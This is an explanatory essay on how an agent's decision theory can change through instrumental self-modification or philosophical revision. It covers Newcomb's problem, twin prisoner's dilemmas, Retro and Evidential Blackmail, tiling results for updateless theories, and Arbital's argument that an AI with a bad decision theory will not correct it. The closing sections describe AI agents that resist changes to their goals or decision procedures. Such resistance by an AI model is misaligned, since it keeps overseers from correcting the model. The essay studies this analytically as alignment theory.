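# Instrumental self-modification and philosophical revision of an agent's decision theory

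## Two ways an agent's decision theory can change

A decision theory is a rule for which option an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. The agent may be a person or a computer program. Philosophers have proposed several such rules and disagree about which is correct. An agent that follows one may later switch to another.

An agent's decision theory can change in two ways. In instrumental self-modification, the agent works out, using its current theory, that it would do better with a different one, and so replaces it. In philosophical revision, the agent changes its theory because an argument convinces it that the old one was wrong. In some problems, these two processes lead the same agent to opposite choices. The simplest example is Newcomb's problem, which first divided decision theorists into camps.

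### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"). Some time earlier, a predictor studied the agent and forecast its choice. If the predictor expected the agent to take only box B, it put the million in. If it expected the agent to take both, it left box B empty. The predictor has since gone, and nobody can now change what the boxes hold. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use, the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The payoffs are these:

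| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxers argue that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, whatever the predictor expected. One-boxers point out that with a good predictor, nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1,000,000 and nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000.

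The statistician Radford Neal (2026) observes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate have not settled Newcomb's problem. Neal, who defends two-boxing in all realistic versions, also sets out the problem's exact conditions. One is that the agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and is free to reconsider its earlier views and reach a different conclusion. So an agent can change its mind about decision theory itself between the prediction and the choice without breaking the rules of the problem.

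### How four kinds of agent choose

The theories in this debate share one formula. An agent lists the possible outcomes of an act, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of the act a, U(o) is the value of the outcome o, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of o supposing that the agent does a. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the theories differ in how they interpret the arrow, that is, in what an agent should hold fixed and what it should let vary when it supposes that it performs an act.

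Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that has the best expected outcome conditional on its choosing it. It treats its own choice as evidence about the state of the world. Taking one box is strong evidence that box B is full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes one box, and with these payoffs it would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

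Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The agent cannot affect the contents of box B, so it uses the same probability p that the box is full for both acts. One-boxing then has an expected value of p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of p, so a CDT agent always takes both boxes. In *Can you control the past?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) gives an example with p at 1%, where one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000.

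Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that the procedure is run or predicted. They compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, so will the other. A predictor that models the agent well in effect works through the agent's own reasoning, so when an FDT agent supposes that it will decide to take one box, it also supposes that the predictor's model reached that decision. It therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and takes one box.

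EDT and FDT nonetheless give different answers to a second problem. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An agent following EDT in its standard form refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not contain a model of the agent's reasoning and so does not depend on the outcome of that reasoning. A CDT agent also smokes, since smoking does not cause the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT has a difficulty of its own. It requires supposing that a fixed procedure gives a different output on the same input, which is logically impossible, and nobody yet has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such suppositions.

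The fourth kind of choice is updateless. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before it observed anything, where a policy specifies what to do for each possible observation, and then follows it whatever it observes. The effect is clearer when both boxes are transparent, because in the ordinary problem the agent sees nothing that reveals what is in box B. Suppose the agent can see the million in box B, and the predictor put it there only if it expected the agent to leave box A behind on seeing two full boxes. CDT and EDT agents now both take everything, because once an agent has seen the million, taking the extra $1,000 neither removes it nor counts as evidence that it is missing. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000 because that policy looked best before it saw the boxes, since agents who have that policy are the ones who find box B full.

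Being updateless determines the standpoint from which an agent compares its options, but not what it takes to vary with them. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) can therefore describe an updateless variant of CDT, while *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft guide on the explanatory website Arbital, gives a formula for FDT that already chooses among whole policies. When box B is opaque again, an updateless agent that reasons as EDT or FDT does takes one box, as it would without being updateless. An updateless agent that reasons causally takes one box if its standpoint lies before the prediction, because from there its policy can still influence what the predictor does.

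### The two processes defined

Installing a new decision procedure is an act like any other, and an agent can evaluate it like any other. Suppose that at time t an agent follows the theory T and is able to rewrite itself. For each procedure D that it could install, it calculates the expected utility of installing D, using T's own reading of the arrow and the beliefs it has at t. It then installs the procedure with the highest score:

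successor = the D that maximises EU(install D), as calculated by T at time t

The result is T's successor, which forum writers call "son of CDT", "son of EDT" and so on. If the agent already runs the best available procedure, it would keep that procedure when given the chance to replace it, which makes the procedure a fixed point.

That definition depends on T and t but not on whether D is correct. If a rich eccentric were about to reward everyone who picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet, an agent could have excellent reason to make itself follow that rule. Yudkowsky and Soares use the alphabetical rule as their example of a bad decision theory that a contrived problem can reward. Carlsmith makes the same point about beliefs. For enough money, it might be worth making oneself believe that Paris is in Ohio, but the belief would still be false.

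In philosophical revision, an agent changes its judgement of which theory is correct for reasons other than the payoff of the change. Those reasons may be arguments, general principles or verdicts about particular cases, and they may even concern money. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Wolfgang Spohn (2012) describes having been an "ardent two-boxer" from 1976 onwards. Two-boxers standardly explain why they end up poorer by saying that the predictor rewards irrational people. After about three decades, Spohn came to find that answer self-pitying and simply wrong. He changed his mind because he took two-boxers' poverty as evidence that something had gone wrong in the theory, not in order to get rich.

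Spohn's case also shows that an agent can revise its decision theory without adopting the rival one. He still regards himself as a causal decision theorist, but he has revised his account of CDT. He argues that the agent's decision, as a state of mind that can exist before the agent acts, is a common cause of the prediction and the act, and that causal reasoning that takes this into account favours one box. He adds in a footnote that Richard Jeffrey, whose work gave rise to EDT, changed his mind several times.

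Two further distinctions help separate the processes. The first is between a standard of right choice and a procedure for choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the formula for EDT can be read as a constraint on which probabilities should guide a choice, or as a step-by-step algorithm that a person or a machine could carry out. The same is true of the other theories. Someone can accept CDT as the standard that makes a choice right and, for that reason, want to use a different procedure, just as an insomniac who wants to sleep does well to stop trying.

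The other distinction is between an agent's running theory, the rule that produces its choices, and its believed theory, the rule it judges to be correct. Instrumental self-modification changes the running theory. A CDT agent that installs a one-boxing procedure may still believe that CDT is correct and that installing the procedure was the right choice by CDT's standards. Philosophical revision changes the believed theory, and the running theory may or may not change with it. Spohn's paper is good evidence of what he came to believe about Newcomb's problem, but weaker evidence of what he would choose if he faced it.

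### Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday

Suppose an agent that follows CDT faces Newcomb's problem over three days. On Monday the predictor studies the agent, makes its prediction and fills the boxes. On Tuesday the agent's decision theory changes in one of the two ways. On Wednesday the agent chooses which boxes to take. This example is adapted from one on Arbital, in which a CDT agent gains the power to rewrite itself at seven in the morning.

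Suppose first that the change is instrumental. On Tuesday the agent compares a procedure that will take one box on Wednesday with a procedure that will take two. It is still a CDT agent, and nothing it does on Tuesday can affect what the predictor did on Monday, so it assigns the same probability p to box B being full under both procedures. Installing the one-boxing procedure is worth p × $1,000,000, and installing the two-boxing procedure is worth $1,000 more. The agent would have made the same calculation on Wednesday. It therefore installs a successor that takes both boxes in this problem, whatever else the successor does differently.

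A CDT agent would not install one-boxing on Tuesday because of a prediction made on Monday, even if the predictor could foresee the modification. One objection is that a predictor who foresaw on Monday that the agent would install one-boxing would have filled box B, so the agent should install it. Arbital grants that the predictor foresees the modification, but the objection treats Tuesday's decision as if it settled Monday's prediction. A CDT agent does not reason that way, and if it did, it would have been a one-boxer to begin with. In the discussion below Carlsmith's essay, a commenter named dxu describes two committed CDT reasoners who talk the problem over and adopt a better procedure. They would still two-box against any prediction made before their talk, even if the predictor had foreseen how the talk would end.

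The CDT agent has one way to escape this reasoning. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and that an agent unable to tell whether it is the original or the simulation has a causal reason to take one box, because its choice may be what the predictor uses to make the prediction. The example here assumes that the agent is sure it is not a simulation.

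Now suppose that the change on Tuesday is philosophical. The agent hears a convincing argument for EDT or FDT, and the theory it acts on changes to match its new belief. On Wednesday it takes one box. The date of the prediction does not matter to it as it did to the CDT agent, because neither EDT nor FDT limits an agent to considering what its act can cause. If the predictor foresaw on Monday that the argument would succeed, box B holds $1,000,000. If the predictor assumed that the agent would keep following CDT, box B is empty and the agent gets nothing, which is $1,000 less than it would have gotten if nobody had persuaded it.

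The persuaded agent should take into account the risk that the predictor did not foresee its persuasion, but even a large risk is acceptable. Let q be the probability that the predictor foresaw both the persuasion and the resulting choice. If it did not, box B is empty. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one box whenever q is above one in a thousand. The threshold is the same under FDT, as long as foreseeing the persuasion meant modelling the agent's new reasoning. Below the threshold, even an agent that sincerely accepts either theory should take both boxes.

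The predictor in this example must foresee a change of mind. Spohn would say that in a rational agent there is less to foresee than it seems, because people have settled answers to questions they have never considered, and an agent that deliberates in front of the boxes may be discovering that it was committed to one box all along. Neal objects that this contradicts common sense, since people do reconsider a view and come to quite a different one. Neal seems right about most cases, but the example works without Spohn's claim, as long as the predictor has some ability to tell which arguments will persuade which agents.

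In this example, the two processes conflict. According to CDT on Tuesday, being persuaded would cost the agent $1,000, because it would leave box A behind on Wednesday and get nothing in return. A CDT agent that expected to hear the argument and be persuaded by it would therefore pay up to $1,000 to avoid hearing it.

### Moving the prediction to Tuesday night

In a variant that differs only in timing, the predictor studies the agent on Tuesday night, after the change, and fills the boxes then. The CDT agent, comparing its options earlier on Tuesday, can causally affect the prediction because the predictor will examine whichever procedure the agent installs. If the predictor is 99% accurate, installing one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and installing two-boxing has an expected value of $11,000, so the agent installs one-boxing.

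Hardly anyone disputes this result. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, notes that all decision theories recommend irrevocably resolving to take one box if the agent can do so before the predictor examines it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the point uncontroversial, and explains that the agent has to bind its future self, turning it into something like an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding again. A good intention is not enough, because an agent still running CDT on Wednesday would reason that the predictor had gone and take both boxes.

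The agent persuaded of EDT or FDT on Tuesday also takes one box, and needs no binding, because one-boxing is what its new theory supports on Wednesday as well. If the predictor makes no mistakes about the agent it examines, the cases come out as follows:

| | Predictor studies the agent on Monday | Predictor studies the agent on Tuesday night |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent installs its successor on Tuesday | Takes both boxes, gets $1,000 | Takes one box, gets $1,000,000 |
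| Agent becomes convinced of EDT or FDT on Tuesday | Takes one box, gets $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw the persuasion and $0 if not | Takes one box, gets $1,000,000 |

According to Arbital, the successor's choice depends on when the predictor got its information. If the predictor announces its forecast on Tuesday night but bases it on a scan from Monday, the successor takes both boxes again, since its installation on Tuesday has no effect on Monday's scan. The two agents have different theories, though they can look the same from the right-hand column alone, because the successor's procedure includes the date on which a CDT agent last did the calculation. It treats predictions differently depending on whether the predictor's information dates from before or after then.

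The starting theory matters here as much as the date. Suppose an EDT agent takes the first agent's place on Tuesday, after Monday's prediction, and chooses a procedure for Wednesday. For this agent, installing one-boxing is good news about what the predictor did on Monday, so it installs or keeps one-boxing. The two agents have the same preferences, know the same facts, face the same boxes, and can rewrite themselves completely, but they end up with different procedures because each uses its own theory to choose.

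Two questions follow, and both apply well beyond Newcomb's problem. The first is what could lead agents that begin with different decision theories to end with the same one. Wei Dai, who proposed an updateless decision theory in 2009, looks to philosophical reasoning for this. The second is what could make an agent's first theory still shape its choices after every rewrite. Instrumental self-modification is the obvious candidate, and Soares and Fallenstein have worked out in general terms what a self-modifying CDT agent keeps.

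## The view that self-modification preserves the starting theory

Soares and Fallenstein reject the hope that designers could leave the choice of decision theory to an AI system itself. An intelligent system has reason to improve how it makes decisions, so designers might hope that it would repair a bad theory unaided, and that systems that began with different theories would all arrive at the same good one. Soares and Fallenstein accept that a CDT or EDT agent that could rewrite itself would remove many of its theory's failures. But each agent judges the possible replacements by the theory it already follows, so a flaw in that theory can also distort its judgement of the repairs.

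### A twin prisoner's dilemma in four steps

Their central example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical, deterministic agents. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating with the other, and each knows that the other is identical. An agent's payoffs are these:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Identical agents will make the same choice, so each gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. But a CDT agent treats the probability p that its twin cooperates as fixed, because it cannot affect the twin's choice. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Defecting is better whatever p is, so both twins defect and get 1.

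Soares and Fallenstein spread the problem over four dates:

1. At t = 1 there is a single agent, which can rewrite itself.
2. At t = 2 someone copies the agent.
3. At t = 3 the original and the copy can each rewrite themselves.
4. At t = 4 they play the prisoner's dilemma against each other.

At t = 1 the CDT agent sees that the copy will inherit whatever procedure the agent installs now. If it keeps CDT, both will defect and it will get 1. If it installs a procedure that cooperates with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so it gives up CDT.

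Now suppose the agent missed that chance and still follows CDT at t = 3. The copy already exists, so nothing the original does to itself will change the copy. Installing cooperation is worth 2p and installing defection is worth 2p + 1, just as if the agent were choosing its move in the game, so it refuses to rewrite itself. The copy runs the same code and also refuses, so each gets 1 when both could have had 2.

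The agent has the same preferences at both dates, but it counts different events as effects of its choice. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of working out what would happen under each act. The second part of a CDT agent's target changes as events move out of its causal reach. At t = 1 the agent can foresee this change, which is a loss by its standards at that time, so it will give something up to prevent it.

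In general, a CDT agent that modifies itself at time t installs a successor that from then on chooses whatever would be best according to the causal picture at t. In that picture, the rewrite can affect any copy made later and any prediction based on a later look at the agent's code, but it cannot affect copies and predictions that stem from an earlier look. An ordinary CDT agent would draw a new picture at every later decision, but the successor keeps using the old one. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the successor would do well in all Newcomb-like problems (those in which others act on information about how the agent decides) that began after t, and badly in those that began before.

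Arbital gives a single rule for the agent that rewrites itself at seven in the morning, so the agent does not have to list the problems it expects to meet. Its successor follows logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes FDT, for correlations that form after seven, and CDT for correlations that formed earlier. In a prisoner's dilemma against a selfish clone, the successor cooperates if the clone was made after seven and defects if it was made before, even though the older clone will rewrite itself in the same way as soon as it can.

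A CDT agent that cannot rewrite itself has the same conflict between its earlier and later judgements. In Arbital's example, the agent might pay $100 before the predictor arrives to have an assistant threaten to shoot it unless it leaves box A behind. Once the predictor has gone, it would pay another $100 to send the assistant away. Rewriting settles this conflict in favour of the earlier judgement. Whether the conflict refutes CDT is a separate question from which decision theory the agent ends up with after rewriting itself.

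A CDT agent that modifies itself to one-box still judges modifications by their causal effects, so it has not become an EDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments. The first, which takes effect before the prediction, is to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The second is to refuse to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. The agent accepts the first commitment because it makes the predictor more likely to fill the box. It rejects the second because not smoking would cost it $1,000 without improving its chances of survival.

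The agent would not go further and install FDT outright, although an FDT successor would collect the million even when the prediction is old. The agent estimates the gain by CDT's own method, by which one-boxing on an old prediction only loses $1,000, as it did after Monday's prediction. The estimate would change only if installing FDT led the predictor to look again and refill the boxes, but then the relevant prediction would be a new one.

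### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that does badly in problems that began in the past can't count on meeting fewer of them over time, because other people can create such problems at will. Anyone who has the agent's original source code can base a prediction on it, and according to CDT, no later rewrite affects what the original code would do.

They first give a simpler case, Counterfactual Blackmail. An AI system has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher, who is known for honesty and can predict the system perfectly from its source code, has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the system and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the system can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher is risk-averse and will release the virus only if sure of getting the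 money. A system that follows CDT pays, because by then $100 million is the smaller loss. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but would not have done so if the system had been certain to refuse. A CDT agent that expected someone to steal its code would therefore pay to commit itself in advance to refusing.

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code, and the order of events is as follows:

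1. The researcher obtains a copy of the original code.
2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, gets a chance to install a patch that would make it refuse to pay.
3. The researcher predicts what the agent will do, taking into account its chance to install the patch, and releases the virus only if the agent is going to pay.
4. If the virus is out, the agent either pays $100 million or suffers $150 million in damage.

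The agent's possible losses are these:

| | Researcher predicts payment and releases the virus | Researcher predicts refusal and does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch | $150 million | $0 |
| Agent rejects the patch | $100 million | $0 |

Since the researcher predicts perfectly, an agent that installs the patch loses nothing and an agent that rejects it loses $100 million. A CDT agent, however, compares the two rows within each column. To make the prediction, the researcher reasons about an instance of the agent that starts from the old code, and the agent has no causal influence over what that instance decides. Let r be the probability that the instance rejects the patch, in which case the researcher releases the virus. The CDT agent then calculates:

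Expected loss from installing the patch = r × $150 million

Expected loss from rejecting the patch = r × $100 million

By this calculation the patch costs r × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that r can consistently be 1, depending on how one constructs the causal graph. The agent is then certain that the virus is coming and that the patch would lose it an extra $50 million. It would pay any smaller amount, such as $49 million, to stop someone from forcing the patch on it. It would then pay the researcher as well and finish $149 million poorer, when accepting the patch would have cost it nothing.

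Acting earlier does not help against a predictor who works from the agent's original code, although Arbital's seven o'clock rule might suggest that a CDT agent need only rewrite itself soon enough. Suppose the agent considers a patch against all future retro-blackmailers on its first day, before anyone has taken its code. Any such blackmailer will reason about an instance that starts from the original code, and the CDT agent regards that instance's decision as independent of its own. If the instance installs the patch, the agent is safe whether or not it installs the patch too. If the instance does not, the agent will face the demand and will want to be able to pay.

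An EDT agent in the same position installs the patch. It treats its decision to install as evidence that the researcher's instance does the same, so it expects to lose nothing if it installs and $100 million if it does not. An FDT agent also installs the patch, because it treats the two decisions as a single output of one procedure. The theories divide the same way over Monday's prediction in Newcomb's problem, but here somebody stands to profit from arranging the division.

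The argument assumes that the CDT agent knows it is not the instance inside the researcher's prediction. An agent unsure of this would have a causal reason to install the patch, just as Neal's argument gives an unsure CDT agent a reason to take one box. But predicting an agent does not always require running it. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a predictor who uses only notes on scratch paper, and an agent has little reason to suspect that it exists only in such notes.

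### Evidential Blackmail

Most of Soares and Fallenstein's argument is about CDT. They say in one sentence that EDT is unstable in a similar way and for similar reasons. They leave out the calculation, but the figures needed for it are in Evidential Blackmail, which they use earlier in the paper to criticise EDT.

The stock-trading agent has heard rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in. It assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would force a resignation and cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher with access to the agent's code finds out whether there is a scandal, and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. In the message, the researcher explains this arrangement and asks for the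 $100 million, without revealing which case holds.

An EDT agent that receives the message pays. If it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. A CDT agent refuses because paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. David Lewis, a defender of CDT, called EDT's approach "an irrational policy of managing the news".

Before any message arrives, the EDT agent can compare whole policies:

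Expected loss from a policy of refusing = 0.4% × $150 million = $0.6 million

Expected loss from a policy of paying = 99.6% × $100 million + 0.4% × $150 million = $100.2 million

An agent with a policy of refusing gets the message only if there is a scandal, which loses it $150 million. An agent with a policy of paying gets the message whenever there is no scandal, and pays $100 million. In the remaining 0.4% of cases, it gets no message and loses $150 million to the scandal. At this stage the choice of policy is no evidence about the scandal, so refusing is better by EDT's standard, by $99.6 million. The EDT agent therefore rewrites itself to refuse.

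The timing of a rewrite matters to a CDT agent because the result depends on which events it can still affect, whereas for an EDT agent the result depends on what it already knows. If the EDT agent can first rewrite itself only after receiving the message, installing a refusal would be evidence of a scandal, so it remains an agent that pays. If the researcher has made the prediction but the agent has not yet heard anything, the agent still installs a refusal, because it treats the rewrite as evidence about what the researcher predicted.

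Treutlein (2017) points out in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that if the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent cannot tell whether it is in the simulation. This uncertainty moves decision theories' answers towards those of updateless theories. An EDT agent that took it into account might refuse even after reading the message, and would then have less need to rewrite itself.

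### Where the two successors differ

Both agents have now abandoned their original theories, and their successors behave alike in many problems. However, the successors behave differently in the twin case if the first chance to rewrite comes at t = 3, after the copying. The CDT agent sticks with defection, as before. For the EDT agent, installing cooperation is strong evidence that its twin, which has the same code and faces the same choice, is installing cooperation too. The EDT agent therefore expects 2 from cooperation and 1 from defection, so its successor cooperates.

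The same reasoning gives the following results for the problems so far:

| Problem | Successor of CDT | Successor of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Twin dates from after the rewrite | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Twin dates from before the rewrite | Defects | Cooperates |
| Newcomb's problem, predictor studies the agent after the rewrite | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Newcomb's problem, predictor studies the agent before the rewrite | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
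| Retro Blackmail | Pays | Refuses |
| Evidential Blackmail, rewrite before any message | Refuses | Refuses |

In these problems each successor is a fixed point. CDT's successor would reject a patch that made it cooperate with the older twin because, by the causal reasoning it has kept, it cannot affect the twin's choice and the patch would lower its payoff by 1. EDT's successor would reject a patch that made it defect because it judges the patch by the correlation that its parent saw between the twin's choice and its own. Each could understand the other's procedure completely, predict how it would fare in every case, and still prefer its own. The central argument against convergence is that greater intelligence would improve these predictions without changing the standard by which each successor ranks them.

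People are less certain about the details of EDT's successor. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that it cooperates based on the correlations its parent had at the time of the rewrite, not on its own. For example, suppose Alice and Bob each deploy a program, and the two programs play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice, who follows EDT, can deploy either a program that always defects or an updateless EDT program. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy an updateless EDT program, and that if she does too, the two programs would almost certainly act alike. But she doesn't think her choice of program is evidence about what Bob deploys or what his program will do.

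If deployed, Alice's updateless program would cooperate, because it calculates that cooperating costs $1 and has a 50% chance of bringing $10, for an expected gain of $4. But Alice chooses which program to deploy before it runs, and she expects to receive the same amount from Bob's program whichever she picks. She saves $1 by deploying the one that defects. A CDT agent in her place would do the same, since its choice would have no effect on Bob's program.

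Finnveden expects EDT's successor to keep looking for evidence about which agents its parent's decision correlated with, and to change whom it helps accordingly, but not to substitute its own correlations for its parent's. Finnveden derives this under a "no prediction" assumption, which excludes cases where one party can observe or predict the other's choice. If Alice and Bob could each see what the other had deployed, the updateless program would be much better. The result therefore applies directly to twins who merely reason alike, and less directly to the predictors in Newcomb's problem and the blackmail cases.

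### Updateless theories and successors

The successors resemble updateless agents. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, has claimed that a decision theory's updateless version and its successor are the same thing.

The claim came from a problem with logical facts. An updateless agent must choose a policy without using its observations. But an agent learns some facts, such as the millionth digit of π, by calculation, and it has to calculate to choose a policy, so it might work out the digit even if the digit were hidden from it. Garrabrant proposes giving the part of the agent that chooses the policy a small, fixed amount of computation. Anything this part cannot work out within that limit counts as an observation, and the policy specifies how to respond to it. In effect, a limited agent chooses which program to run when it has more computing power. An agent that rewrites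 itself before it gains computing power does the same. Garrabrant concludes that any agent that can rewrite itself and gains computing power over time becomes the updateless version of its former self.

The limited agent needs a decision procedure to choose the policy, and updatelessness does not determine which one. Garrabrant thinks that people often take it to be EDT. If it is CDT, the agent chooses its policy using the frozen causal picture that Soares and Fallenstein describe, and they find that an updateless variant of CDT still pays up in Retro Blackmail. Making a theory updateless therefore does not replace the starting theory, because the agent still uses the starting theory to choose its policy.

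Developers must also choose the size of the budget, which is difficult because an agent with too small a budget commits itself to a policy based on poor guesses about logic, while one with too large a budget works out facts that weaken its bargaining position, such as what commitments its rivals have made. Developers who each want their own system to commit first would have reason to cut the budget below the otherwise best level.

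Finnveden's example also counts against reading Garrabrant's claim literally. Under the most natural updateless version of EDT, the program chooses whichever of its own actions would be best by Alice's prior, so it cooperates with Bob's program. The successor Alice wants does not cooperate. One can save the claim by saying that an updateless agent follows whatever policy its parent, using its own theory, would have chosen when rewriting itself, but that is nearly the definition of a successor.

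A successor also inherits what its parent had learned. The standard illustration is Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging. In the version in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, provided that the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10). An EDT agent that rewrites itself before the toss installs that policy, and so does a CDT agent if the predictor will examine it after the rewrite. An agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying, and would not install a procedure that pays on this toss under either theory. In the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, the advice to an EDT agent is to become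 updateless with respect to the prior it has when it modifies itself. An agent that took this advice would keep everything it had learned up to that point.

### When an agent trusts its later self

Even if CDT and EDT both recommend their own replacement, other theories may not. Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that, under certain assumptions, two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT) do not recommend their own replacement. In their terms, an earlier stage of an agent trusts a later stage if it would not prefer to modify the later stage when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them over time.

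One version, UDT 1.1, chooses its entire policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. For any such policy, they construct another that produces the same outward behaviour without the modification. For example, a robot that would have altered its circuits with a soldering iron instead pretends to do so, then acts as the altered robot would have. The proof assumes that the environment is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour, so the two policies are equally good.

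Demski and colleagues do not find this result very satisfying. When one calculation settles everything in advance, the agent has no later decisions to trust, and no realistic agent could make all its decisions at once. So they turn to UDT 1.0, in which the agent waits for an observation and then chooses the single response that would be best according to its original prior. Such an agent has to trust decisions it has not yet worked out.

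But UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it this is the second round, and asks again. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If the agent believes it probably presses red in the other round, it presses red in this one. It would do better to turn itself into UDT 1.1. A theorem for UDT 1.0 must therefore exclude such traps, and in one version Demski and colleagues assume there are none. They prove that the agent then trusts itself, but object that their proof relies on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent's decisions are good.

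In Demski and colleagues' most ambitious theorem, the agent instead trusts itself because it knows that its later choices will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, though it does not know what those choices will be. The theorem requires five assumptions. Besides knowing its own rule, the agent must face a fair environment and must not need to coordinate its separate decisions. Each self-modification may change only one response and may not force further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its best future action as accurately as if it knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call the restrictions on self-modification severe and present all their results as preliminary sketches.

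They also point out that an agent with limited computing power starts with a terrible prior, because it has not yet had time to think. Its early beliefs could be almost anything, so it is questionable whether the agent should act on the commitments those beliefs would have favoured. They conjecture that better rules for reasoning about unfinished calculations would help, but have not proved it.

The theorems support the idea that UDT is a fixed point, since an agent that already follows UDT has no incentive to leave it under the stated assumptions. They do not show that other theories lead to UDT, and a CDT agent has no incentive to adopt it, since it rejects the patch in Retro Blackmail. Demski and colleagues also score each action by its expected utility conditional on the agent's taking it, as EDT does, so they have already settled Garrabrant's free parameter in EDT's favour. Their proofs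 hold the prior fixed too. Two UDT agents with different priors could both satisfy the assumptions, and neither would then have a reason to adopt the other's prior.

The conclusion that an agent "does not strictly prefer" to modify itself is also weaker than it may sound, because it permits indifference. For example, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility is above some threshold may keep that procedure, but it can also approve a successor that maximises expected utility instead.

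### Why a bad decision theory does not correct itself

Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* includes decision theories among the properties that self-improvement does not change. A property is of this kind if it can take several values and an agent with any one of them wants to keep that value. Goals are the standard example. Gandhi, who does not want to kill anyone, would refuse a pill that would make him want to, because he can foresee what he would do after taking it. An AI that wants only to make paperclips would refuse to become an AI that wants something else. Prior probabilities are much like goals in this respect, since an agent normally wants its copies to start from its own prior or an updated version of it.

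Arbital includes decision theories because the successor of CDT and UDT both seem to be consistent under reflection, but in different ways. Factual errors and gaps in ability are different because they get in the way of what the AI is trying to do, and it can recognise them as faults by its own standards. If an AI misunderstands general relativity, loses to people at poker or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin, its designers can expect the problem to disappear as the AI gets better at understanding the world. A CDT agent that gives in to retro-blackmail, however, may have no false beliefs about the researcher, the virus or the money. It has calculated that correcting this behaviour would make things worse. Arbital concludes that designers cannot rely on an AI with a bad decision theory to correct it, and gives this as one reason why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which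 published Soares and Fallenstein's paper, studies decision theory rather than computer vision.

A commenter on the Arbital page accepts that such properties will not fix themselves, but suggests that designers could build a system whose goal is to defer to human judgement, including the judgements people would reach after reflection. The system would treat its decision theory as provisional and adopt whichever theory people came to endorse. The commenter finds this more promising than choosing the right theory in advance, because deferring to people about values already seems to require the same techniques. Someone replies that this may only move the problem into the system's model of human judgement. The system might learn a simple rule that fits everything people approved of during training but fails in a case nobody had considered.

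Deference is compatible with Soares and Fallenstein's argument. The system would still use the interim theory to calculate, but it would now have a goal that favours replacing that theory. A CDT agent without such a goal would keep treating old correlations as CDT does. People who accept this disagree about how much harm it would do, for instance when the agent faces an ultimatum.

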